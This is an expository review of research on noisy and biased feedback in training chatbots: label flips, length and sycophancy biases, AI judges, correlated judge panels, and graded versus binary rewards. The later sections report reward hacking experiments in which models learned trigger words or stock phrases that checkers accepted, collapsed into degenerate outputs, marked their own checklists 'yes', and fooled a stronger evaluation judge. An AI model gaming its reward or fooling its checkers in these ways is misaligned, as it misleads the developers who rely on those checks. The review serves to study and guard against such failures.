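In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) study when a model still ranks responses correctly despite noisy feedback. They analyse methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO scores a response by how much its log-probability has changed since the start of training.

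In one model of annotator error, each label flips with the same probability ε. In another, raters choose the better response with probability σ(true difference/ω), where σ is the logistic function, so close pairs produce more errors than clear ones. For a true difference of 1, raters choose the better response 73% of the time at ω = 1 and 56% at ω = 4.

For flipped labels, Im and Li prove that the share of wrong rankings stays close to zero as long as

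ε ≤ ½ − (constant) × ((2 + γ)/γ) × √(log *N*/*N*)

Here *N* is the number of training examples and γ measures how tightly the examples of each class cluster. Raising *N* from 1,000 to 100,000 brings the tolerable flip rate about eight times closer to one half. Lowering γ from 2 to 0.2 makes the last term 5.5 times as large, and offsetting that takes roughly 40 to 50 times as many examples. Many random flips are therefore tolerable when the classes are well separated.

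The proof assumes a simplified setting in which the examples form two clusters, each preference concerns a single pair of possible answers, and training stops early. Im and Li report that experiments on real language models agree with their analysis, but the theorem doesn't cover biases that favour one kind of response.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much a chatbot can gain from a given number of comparisons. In simplified form, their limit is

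largest gain = (spread of true quality) × √(2 × the smaller of *K* and log(*pM*))

*M* is the number of comparisons, *p* is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt, and *K* limits how far training may move the chatbot from its original behaviour. The same limit holds whether the labels are error-free or have Bradley-Terry noise.

The noise matters less as comparisons accumulate. Aouad and colleagues prove this with a procedure that scores each response by the share of its comparisons it wins. As the number of comparisons grows, the true quality of the top scorer approaches that of the best response. But the square root of the logarithm grows slowly, so with *p* = 1 and *K* large, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only 25%.

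In a test of the formula, a 70-billion-parameter reward model served as the source of true quality, and smaller models were trained on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results, and it remained a good fit with noisy labels.

These labels had independent errors around the true quality, but a bias shared by the raters would have a different effect. Suppose raters respond to quality plus an irrelevant feature, both normally distributed, and the feature varies half as much as quality. Choosing the top scorer then yields only 1/√(1 + 0.5²) ≈ 89% of the gain available without the bias. If the feature varies as much as quality, the figure is 71%. More comparisons increase the total gain, but the percentage lost to the bias stays the same.

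### Random flips against flips tied to length

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, compared random and systematic label errors. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses with some of the labels flipped. In one version they flipped pairs at random, and in the other they chose pairs by response length so that the flips created a preference for shorter responses.

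The experiment included DPO, a variant called Dr.DPO that is meant to withstand noisy labels, and their own method, GAPO. GAPO makes a small change to the model that lowers the average score difference in a batch of pairs. Pairs whose difference shrinks most under this change then get less weight in training. The table shows how often each trained model ranked test pairs correctly:

| Method | Type of flip | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
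|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Random | 63.3% | 62.3% | 62.9% | 58.5% | 57.0% |
| DPO | By length | 63.3% | 51.7% | 54.3% | 54.3% | 52.0% |
| Dr.DPO | Random | 66.2% | 65.4% | 64.2% | 62.7% | 58.8% |
| Dr.DPO | By length | 66.2% | 62.1% | 49.2% | 48.3% | 44.9% |
| GAPO | Random | 66.8% | 65.6% | 64.9% | 62.8% | 59.8% |
| GAPO | By length | 66.8% | 63.3% | 58.3% | 56.6% | 52.0% |

Flipping 10% of the labels at random lowered DPO's score by one point, while flipping 10% based on length lowered it by almost 12. Dr.DPO performed well with random flips but did worse than guessing once length-based flips reached 20% of the labels. A method's performance with random errors therefore does not reliably predict its performance with systematic errors.

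The size of the gap calls for some caution because the test labels came from the same kind of human raters as the original training labels. If those raters favoured longer responses, a model that learned to prefer shorter ones would lose accuracy partly because it no longer shared their bias. Im and Li also cite concerns that more than 25% of the labels in this dataset are noisy, so the labels probably contain errors even in the column for 0% flips.

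GAPO's advantage is also smaller than its high accuracy suggests. In a separate experiment on a larger model, Mistral-7B, randomly flipping 20% of the labels lowered GAPO's win rate against a reference chatbot from 35.7% to 27.8%, after an adjustment for response length. The win rate of SimPO, a related method, fell from 32.1% to 25.1%. GAPO stayed ahead, but its win rate fell slightly more than SimPO's (slightly less without the length adjustment). GAPO's weights only partly separated good labels from bad. Among the fifth of pairs with the lowest weights, 30.1% had flipped labels, compared with 20% overall, so most of these pairs had correct labels.

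Cho and colleagues found that reward learning is vulnerable to systematic errors. They used only binary labels, so their results don't show whether strength ratings would have reduced this vulnerability.

### Length, confidence and agreement

Real raters have systematic biases. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues found that longer responses accounted for much of chatbots' apparent improvement from training on preferences. A reward based on length alone reproduced most of that improvement.

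Confident wording can mislead raters. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo varied how assertive responses were and found that this changed how many factual errors annotators noticed. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views, and that they sometimes chose a convincing response that agreed with the user over a correct one that didn't.

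A bias toward longer responses would also appear in strength ratings if it affects how good a response seems. Suppose raters judge the quality difference plus a bonus *b* for the longer response, then choose a level according to the thresholds of ordinal regression. Merging the levels above one threshold into "better" and the rest into "not better" gives a binary label that depends on the same sum. With enough data, a model trained on either format would therefore learn the same length bonus. If grades make learning more efficient, a model trained on them would also learn the bias from fewer pairs.

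Grades could still reduce the effect of the bias if it mostly produces weak preferences. For example, raters might favour the longer response only when they are otherwise undecided and call it "slightly better". A loss weight of 1 instead of 3 would limit the effect of those labels. But if a long or confident response impresses raters enough that they call it "significantly better", the same weights would triple the effect.

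The RM-Bench results of Afsharrad and colleagues provide some evidence on style. RM-Bench includes pairs in which the worse response has the more elaborate style, being longer or more heavily formatted, and pairs in which the better response does. The averages over their six combinations of model and dataset were:

| Method | Worse response more elaborate | Better response more elaborate |
|---|---|---|
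| Margin | 37.7% | 85.2% |
| Weight | 39.1% | 82.5% |
| Soft target | 34.2% | 83.1% |
| Symmetric ordinal regression | 39.3% | 83.9% |

All 24 models behind these averages scored below chance when the worse response had the more elaborate style, so training on human strength ratings didn't prevent a style bias. The results don't show whether graded labels increased or reduced this bias relative to binary ones, because the comparison includes no model trained on binary labels. Some of the bias may also come from the language models' earlier training rather than from the raters.

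### Correcting errors with a few trusted labels

A developer who suspects a bias can pay for a small set of careful labels, as in the expert-sampling method of Chew and Williams. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use such labels to estimate a separate error rate for each response. Their raters judge single responses as good or bad instead of comparing two. Let μ be the chance that raters call a good response bad, and ν the chance that they call a bad one good. The method has four steps:

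1. A small network predicts μ and ν for each response.
2. The method replaces every label *y* (1 for good, 0 for bad) with (*y* − ν)/(1 − μ − ν).
3. It matches these recovered labels with trusted labels on similar responses and adjusts the network to bring the two sets closer together.
4. It trains the reward model with a loss that uses the estimated error rates, which amounts to training on the recovered labels.

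If μ = 0.3 and ν = 0.1, "good" becomes 1.5 and "bad" becomes −0.17. A truly good response is labeled 1.5 with probability 0.7 and −0.17 with probability 0.3, so its label averages 1, the correct value. The correction turns binary labels into graded ones that are more extreme than the originals, like the negative smoothing of Wei, Liu and colleagues.

Pan and colleagues tested the method on three datasets with simulated errors whose rate varied from response to response. They kept 5% of the training labels clean. The table shows R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average label:

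| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| One error rate for all responses | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Best rival without trusted labels | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Best rival with trusted labels | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Estimating one error rate for all responses recovered much less than estimating a separate rate for each. This would be expected if the errors depend on the item, and it is a reason to be wary of corrections that assume uniform flips. Chatbots trained with the corrected reward model also did better on safety tests. For example, one scored 0.79 on HarmBench, compared with 0.67 when trained with the uncorrected reward model.

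CleanRM's advantage over rival methods is less certain. Several rivals beat it on every dataset by mean absolute error, another measure of accuracy. The main comparison also doesn't include a reward model trained only on the trusted labels, so it is hard to tell how much the noisy labels contributed.

Strong shared biases are difficult for this method to correct. Suppose raters accept 90% of the bad responses that agree with the user and reject 5% of the good ones. The formula divides by 1 − 0.05 − 0.9 = 0.05, so a "good" label becomes 2 and a "bad" label becomes −18. These values are right on average but vary so much that the model needs a lot of data. If the two error rates add up to 1 or more, the guarantee no longer applies. The trusted labels must also be free of the bias, which may require labellers who check facts instead of reacting as a user would.

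### Why pooled preferences follow a Borda count

Some disagreement about responses comes from lasting differences between raters, as with the two camps who date the start of the war differently. Reward models are usually trained without information about who made each comparison. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell call such missing information "hidden context" and show that ordinary preference learning then ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that adds up how often each option beats the others.

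The reason lies in the Bradley-Terry loss. Suppose raters compare every pair of responses equally often. At the lowest possible loss, the pushes on each response's score cancel out. For response *a*, this means that

sum over the other responses *b* of σ(score of *a* − score of *b*) = sum over *b* of the share of raters who prefer *a* to *b*

The right-hand side is the Borda count of *a*. The left-hand side is larger for responses with higher scores, so the scores rank the responses in the same order as their Borda counts.

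This order can contradict the majority. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worse, and 40% rank them B, C, A:

| Response | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The fitted reward model scores response B highest, although 60% of raters prefer response A to B. It gives A only a 42% chance of beating B. If the developer removed response C from the dataset, A would come first. The ranking therefore depends on which other responses are in the data, and extra votes from the same raters don't change that.

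Aouad and colleagues' procedure also ranks responses by their share of wins. It finds the best response because all the labels in their setting reflect a single true quality plus independent noise. With hidden context, this ranking produces a compromise between groups, and there may be no single best response.

In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues sorted the causes of real disagreements between raters into ten categories under four headings: unclear requests, response style, refusals and annotation errors. Most of the disagreements didn't fit the usual assumption that disagreement is noise. They also found that standard reward models failed to distinguish responses that all raters preferred from those that only a majority preferred.

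Majority labels help to explain this failure because they don't record how many annotators disagreed. Training on vote shares would distinguish split votes from unanimous ones. With a two-thirds share, the loss is lowest at a score difference of 0.69, whereas with a unanimous vote it keeps falling as the difference grows.

Strength ratings change how much each group of raters counts. Suppose raters compare only two responses, A and B, and 60% call A "slightly better" while 40% call B "significantly better". Binary labels favour A by 60 to 40. Loss weights of 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "significantly better" favour B by 120 to 60. Soft targets of 0.75 and 0.95 narrowly favour B, since the average target for A is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.47.

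This may be a better result if the minority does care more, for example because A contains advice that would harm them. But if they simply use the ends of the scale more freely, that habit gives them extra influence under graded labels. The pooled ratings can't show which explanation is right.

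## Graded feedback from AI judges and weaker models

Pooled human preferences mix many raters' standards and ways of using the rating scale. An AI judge replaces these with its own, which affect every label. Grades are easy to get from a judge because a language model already calculates a probability for each possible answer. But developers also use a judge's grades as rewards, and a model in training can learn to produce the responses that the judge overrates.

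### How a judge produces a grade

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Developers can get a grade from it in several ways:

- They take the score that the judge writes, such as 7 out of 9. If the program draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, the score varies from run to run.
- They read the probabilities of all the possible scores or verdicts, which removes the randomness of that last draw.
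- They have the judge reason in writing before it answers, repeat this several times and average the results. The reasoning differs between runs, and averaging reduces the effect of those differences.
- They give the judge a list of criteria, called a rubric, and add up its yes/no answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each criterion has a weight, negative for undesirable properties, and the final reward lies between 0 and 1. Isolated slips partly cancel out, but the total can still mislead if the rubric omits something important.

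*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. As with human raters, asking again reduces only the noise. Suppose a judge gives a long response a 20% probability of scoring 6, 35% of scoring 7, 30% of scoring 8 and 15% of scoring 9. The mean is 7.4, and a score drawn at random has a variance of 0.94. If the response deserves 6.4 and the extra point comes from a bias towards length, the expected squared errors are:

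| Grade | Sampling noise | Squared bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drawn score | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.94 |
| Average of ten drawn scores | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.09 |
| Mean from the token probabilities | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

### Soft labels in Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained a chatbot to be harmless without any human labels for harmfulness. They showed a language model a conversation, two possible replies labeled A and B, and one of 16 written principles, such as choosing the less harmful reply. They rescaled the model's probabilities of answering "A" and "B" to add up to 1 and used them as a soft label. They then trained a reward model on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, and used its scores to train the chatbot. They called this reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

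"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" reports that soft labels gave much better results than binary ones, but gives no figures for the comparison. It suggests this may be because the probabilities used as soft labels were fairly well calibrated. A separate test on questions with known answers supported the claim that they were calibrated.

When the judge reasoned step by step first, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, because the written reasoning had usually already named a choice. Bai and colleagues therefore limited the probabilities. Keeping them between 20% and 80% improved results slightly, and keeping them between 40% and 60% improved results further, so they used the narrower range. Without a limit, the chatbot learned to give more extreme responses.

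Limiting the probabilities this tightly removes most of their information, since labels of 0.99 and 0.7 both become 0.6. If nearly all the labels start outside the range, the result is almost the same as label smoothing that shifts 40% of every label to the other reply, and the reward model is trained toward a score difference of only 0.41. This part of the experiment therefore supports softening labels in general but provides little evidence that the judge's degrees of confidence were useful.

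Later studies also trained models on judges' probabilities, including Lee and colleagues (2024) and Zhai and colleagues (2024). *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) cites both and notes that neither compared the results with training on written verdicts.

### The mean score against the most likely score

Wang and colleagues compared two ways of reading the same judge. Four language models scored responses from 1 to 9, and the researchers used either the most likely score or the mean of the score distribution to pick the better response in each pair. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench's 2,985 pairs, with a tie counting as half right:

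| Judge | Most likely score | Mean score | Most likely, after reasoning | Mean, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 85.1% | 87.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 69.6% | 72.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7% | 72.1% | 60.4% | 63.8% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0% | 75.2% | 64.3% | 64.6% |

Across all their set-ups, which included judging two responses together, the mean won in 92 of 120 cases.

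Almost all of the mean's advantage in the table seems to come from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores were equal for 17% of pairs, and on those pairs the mean picked the better response 72% of the time. Ties get half marks, so raising accuracy on those pairs from 50% to 72% adds 3.7 points, out of a total gain of 4.0. The same calculation for Llama gives 6.7 of 7.1 points. So the mean mostly adds weak preferences that the most likely score leaves out, and seldom improves on a clear verdict. A finer scale was no substitute for the mean, since GPT-4o's most likely scores tied slightly more often (20% of pairs) with 99 possible scores.

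When judges reasoned before scoring, their score distributions narrowed, which made the mean less useful. With scores rescaled to 0–1, the average standard deviation for GPT-4o fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Reasoning still helped the smaller judges when they directly chose the better of two responses.

These judges are now old, but *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also found that scores based on a judge's whole distribution usually beat single decoded scores. The best range of scores to offer a judge varied unpredictably between judges and datasets. The paper's method for combining several judges' distributions, which weights the judges differently for each item, beat the best single judge in 12 of 16 tests.

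All these tests measure agreement with reference judgements. They don't show that training on mean scores produces a better model. A mean score also includes the judge's biases. If a judge slightly favours long responses, the mean will break many ties in favour of the longer response.

### Panels with fewer votes than members

A developer can also ask several different models and use their vote share as the grade. This removes the bias of an individual judge only if the others don't share it. If the errors of *n* judges have the same variance and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average equals that of a smaller number of independent judges:

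effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

As *n* grows, this approaches 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.39, no number of judges is worth more than 2.6 independent ones.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this for nine models from seven families on ChaosNLI, treating the majority of 100 human votes as the right answer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) used pairs of chatbot responses and tested both small open-weight models and recent frontier models. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports the same measure for 21 combinations of model and prompt that labelled e-commerce data.

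| Source | Panel | Error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 10 judges from 5 open-weight models | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 frontier and 5 open-weight judges | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The three frontier judges came from different companies and were right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Earlier studies also found that models share mistakes. Hossain and colleagues cite Goel and colleagues (2025), who found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Kohli cites a study of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues (2025), in which models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on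 some benchmarks.

Some of this correlation could arise because all judges find the same items hard. Kohli simulated independent judges with the same error rates on easy, medium and hard items and predicted that their majority would be right about 94% of the time. The real panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Shared difficulty explained only 7% of the gap. On items that all nine judges got wrong, half of the wrong answers were "contradiction", the right label for only 16.5% of the dataset. Many ChaosNLI items allow more than one reading, so some of these "errors" may be defensible, but the judges still favored the same label.

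When all nine judges agreed, which happened on 319 items, they were right 90.9% of the time, so a vote share of 100% should become a graded label of about 0.91. Weighting the judges by accuracy or applying Dawid and Skene's method closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even when Kohli gave the algorithms the correct answers.

The number of effective votes measures how much the average varies, not how accurate the panel is. In Hossain and colleagues' tests on RewardBench, the majority of the three frontier judges was right 93.3% of the time. The mixed panel had almost three times as many effective votes but was right only 91.5% of the time, because its weaker members lowered its accuracy.

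Choosing judges from different model families helps only in some cases. In *SynthAVE*, judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them, and the panel beat every individual judge. Hossain and colleagues found a similar family effect on one dataset but not on RewardBench.

### Learning from a weaker model

Weak-to-strong training uses a small model's labels to train a larger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a model more capable than themselves. Whether the larger model can surpass the smaller one depends on the pattern of the smaller model's errors. Burns and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* with several sets of labels that had the same error rate. One set came from a weak model. They made the others by flipping some of the correct labels, for example at random, or on the items where a strong model was least confident or most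 confidently correct.

The students' results differed widely even though the labels were equally accurate. Students often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random, because nothing in an item predicted whether its label was wrong. Those trained on a weak model's labels often improved at first and then began to reproduce its errors. A weak model might accept any answer that uses technical vocabulary, and a stronger model can easily learn that rule.

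Stopping early is therefore a natural remedy, and Burns and colleagues recommend only a few passes through the weak labels. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, in its theoretical setting, early stopping doesn't make the estimate approach the truth as data accumulates. Mixing in labels from another source doesn't generally help if those are biased too. Shared bias among human raters imposes the same limit.

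Burns and colleagues varied which labels were wrong but not the label format, so their test doesn't show whether a weak model's probabilities are safer to train on than its verdicts. They could be, if the weak model is less sure when it is wrong. When a student is undecided (50%) about two answers, a binary label pushes it with a strength of 0.5 on each. If the weak model puts 90% on its correct verdicts and 55% on its wrong ones, soft labels push with strengths of 0.4 and 0.05, so a mistake counts an eighth as much as a correct verdict. If the weak model is equally sure of both, mistakes count as much as correct verdicts, as they do with binary labels.

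One result supports using a weak checker's verdicts to adjust the weight of answers rather than to accept or reject them outright. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, describes an experiment in which models trained on their own most common answer to each question. A checker helped choose the answer, although only 25% to 39% of the answers it approved were right. Giving approved answers extra weight in the vote beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding the answers the checker rejected made results worse.

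### Why training finds a judge's mistakes

In the examples so far, the set of labelled items is fixed, so a judge's error affects a fixed share of them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the responses that the judge then grades, and it can write more of the kind that the judge gets wrong. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), works like this:

1. The model writes several responses to the same prompt.
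2. A checker, which may be a program or an AI judge, gives each response a reward.
3. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation.
4. Training makes responses with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

If the checker randomly accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, a right answer receives an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.1. The difference shrinks from 1 to 0.7, but the model can still increase its average reward only by being right more often, so random errors mostly slow learning. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, flipping the rewards on 40% of questions lowered a model's final score on a mathematics test only from 75.9% to 72.0%, but another model collapsed at 30%. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025)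 tested two corrections for known error rates, again 10% and 20%, and both brought results close to those with error-free rewards.

A judge might accept every response that begins with a certain phrase. If the model being trained answers 60% of questions correctly and begins 2% of its responses with that phrase, those responses earn 1 and the others earn 0.6 on average, so training makes the phrase more common. Once nearly every response begins with it, right and wrong answers earn the same reward, and training no longer favors correct ones. The judge's error then affects almost all responses, up from 2% at the start.

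Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested the effects of checker errors using decimal arithmetic, where they could verify every answer. Random errors at rates of 20% and 50% generally delayed learning without much effect on the final result. So did a checker that rejected right answers in a certain format, because the models learned to avoid that format. Checkers that accepted wrong answers containing a particular word did much more damage. Gupta and Joshi report that a model that reached 85.6% with a perfect checker stalled at 64.3% when the checker accepted any response containing "Certainly", and fell to 0.6% when the word was "python". The model could begin a correct solution with "Certainly", but to include "python" it learned to write code followed by an arbitrary number.

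Collapse depended on how often the model produced the trigger by chance and how much the trigger raised its reward. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The checker's initial error rate did not predict collapse, which occurred even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at first.

Real judges have similar weaknesses. In one run described by Gupta and Joshi, 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which its judge tended to accept. In another of their experiments, half the runs collapsed, mostly into empty responses. Bai and colleagues used soft labels, but a milder version of the problem still occurred. With too much training, their chatbot became overly harsh and added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its replies.

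A judge that is equally lenient to every response doesn't cause this problem, because subtracting the group's average removes the leniency. Similarly, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) looks for a growing gap between the training judge's scores and a stronger judge's scores, because a fixed bias in either judge shifts the gap by a constant and can't make it grow.

### What a binary reward throws away

Binary rewards provide no signal when all the responses in a group get the same verdict. If a model writes eight responses to a problem and each has a 5% chance of being correct, all eight fail about 66% of the time.

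*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) compares binary and graded rewards from a formal verifier, which proves that code meets its specification. The graded reward depended on how many of the required conditions the code satisfied. With the other training settings the same, switching from the binary to the graded reward raised success at generating code from 71.0% to 93.5%, but success at repairing annotations only from 75.2% to 76.7%. Formal verifiers make few mistakes about the conditions they check, so this result reflects the information lost by using a binary reward and doesn't test whether graded rewards are robust to a faulty judge.

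With a fallible judge, a graded reward can also reduce noise. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, compared one overall verdict with a checklist of separate requirements, where the reward is the share that the judge marks as met. Their smaller judge, GPT-OSS-20B, recognised only 48% of fully correct responses when it gave one verdict, and it rejected 66% of the others. On single requirements it recognised 87% of those that a response met and rejected 72% of those it didn't. If these rates apply to each of five requirements, with independent errors, the rewards compare as follows:

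| Reward | Average, all five met | Average, four met | Difference | Typical standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| Checklist | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

The differences are similar, but the checklist reward varies much less, so one checklist distinguishes the two responses about as well as seven overall verdicts. But a checklist takes five judgements, so the gain per judgement is modest, and it is smaller still if the judge's errors on different requirements are correlated.

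Partial credit also introduces bias, because a response that breaks one requirement still receives most of the reward even though the user may regard it as a failure. Dash and colleagues prove that a checklist gives a better training signal when the reduction in noise outweighs this bias. Training with checklists and the 20B judge raised a model's score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 73.9% to 84.2%. Training with an error-free rule-based checker raised it to 88.9%. When the untrained model served as its own fixed judge, the score didn't improve.

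A graded reward can do worse than a binary one if it measures the wrong quantity. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on school mathematics questions with reference answers that often ran to dozens of words. Rewarding responses that contained the reference answer, a binary rule, raised accuracy from 43.4% to 57.2%, while a graded rule that rewarded the share of words in common with the reference lowered it to 41.7%. They also report that soft rewards from an AI judge gave more robust results than binary rewards from rules, but that comparison changes both the checker and the reward format.

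### Whether finer grades are easier to exploit

The case against fine grades is that they reward small improvements in the judge's opinion, including undeserved ones. Suppose that flattery raises a judge's probability of "acceptable" by 0.1 on every response. The effect on the reward depends on how the developer turns the probability into a reward:

| Judge's probability | Graded reward | Verdict drawn at random, on average | Most likely verdict |
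|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 → 0.30 | +0.1 | +0.1 | no change |
| 0.45 → 0.55 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +1 |
| 0.80 → 0.90 | +0.1 | +0.1 | no change |

Drawing a binary verdict at random from the judge's probabilities leaves the average bonus from bias unchanged and adds noise. Rounding to the most likely verdict removes the bonus on most prompts but makes it ten times as large near the threshold. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average bonus is about the same in all three columns. If the judge is nearly always sure, rounding lowers the average bonus because few verdicts are close enough to the threshold to flip.

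Rounding a judge's scores to binary verdicts should also make some exploits harder to find. With graded scores, a model can move towards a long, flattering style in small steps if each step raises the reward slightly. With rounded verdicts, the reward doesn't rise until a response crosses the threshold, so the model has to produce the whole exploit at once by chance. Rounding makes genuine improvements harder to find for the same reason.

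GRPO's third step makes the problem worse for graded rewards. If four wrong answers get rewards of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03, subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Rewards ten times as large would give the same results. This rescaling makes graded rewards useful when the small differences reflect real progress, as with the formal verifier. But if the differences reflect the judge's taste in style, the rescaling trains the model toward that style just as strongly. A binary reward would score all four answers the same, so the model would learn nothing from the group.

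Developers disagree about whether AI judges should give graded or binary feedback. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a judge that first marked each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Its developers then merged the middle category into the other two, because judges agreed less with each other and with human experts about it. They argue that binary rewards are clearer and speed up training. However, the doubtful cases are still doubtful after merging, and each now receives a full reward or none.

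Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, recommends at least three grades because a binary verdict shows only whether a hidden score is above a cutoff. If the pass mark is 7, training could move a failing response from 6 to 5.5 and a passing one from 8 to 8.5 without changing either verdict. A second cutoff at 5.7 would reveal the first change. Cole proves that if scores follow a normal distribution, two fixed cutoffs are enough to expose every such stretching of the scale. In tests with 14 artificially stretched criteria, binary verdicts never changed, while three grades gave at least a 96.5% chance of detecting the stretching from 1,024 responses.

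The argument concerns detecting exploitation, so a developer could record three grades for monitoring and still use binary rewards. But exploitation can't be detected on any scale if a flattering style raises a response's score on every criterion in the same proportions as real improvement would. Cole constructed an example in which two models produced identical tables of grades even though their implied accuracy differed by 18 points. Ordinary training never produced such an exact match in his experiments, and his model of real improvement didn't fit the medical dataset he tried.

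Models have learned to exploit both binary and graded rewards. Egashira and colleagues used only binary rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe a medical chatbot trained with a weak judge on rubric totals, which are graded. During training, the share of the judge's newly "met" criteria that were actually unmet rose from 39% to 65%. When Dash and colleagues let a model grade its own checklists while it trained, it learned to answer "yes" to almost everything, and its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1%. These experiments used different judges and tasks, so we can't tell from them which format is safer. A direct test would train one model on a biased judge's grades and another on the same grades rounded to binary labels.

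External checks help with either format, but they have to be frequent. According to Gupta and Joshi, Egashira and colleagues also alternated their faulty checker with a perfect one. When they used the perfect checker on every tenth step, training that would have plateaued was only delayed. Preventing collapse required using it on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger. A stronger AI judge is a less certain safeguard, because it may miss the same errors as the first. In another experiment in the survey, models trained against judges that reasoned before answering learned to write responses that also fooled the stronger judge reserved for evaluation.
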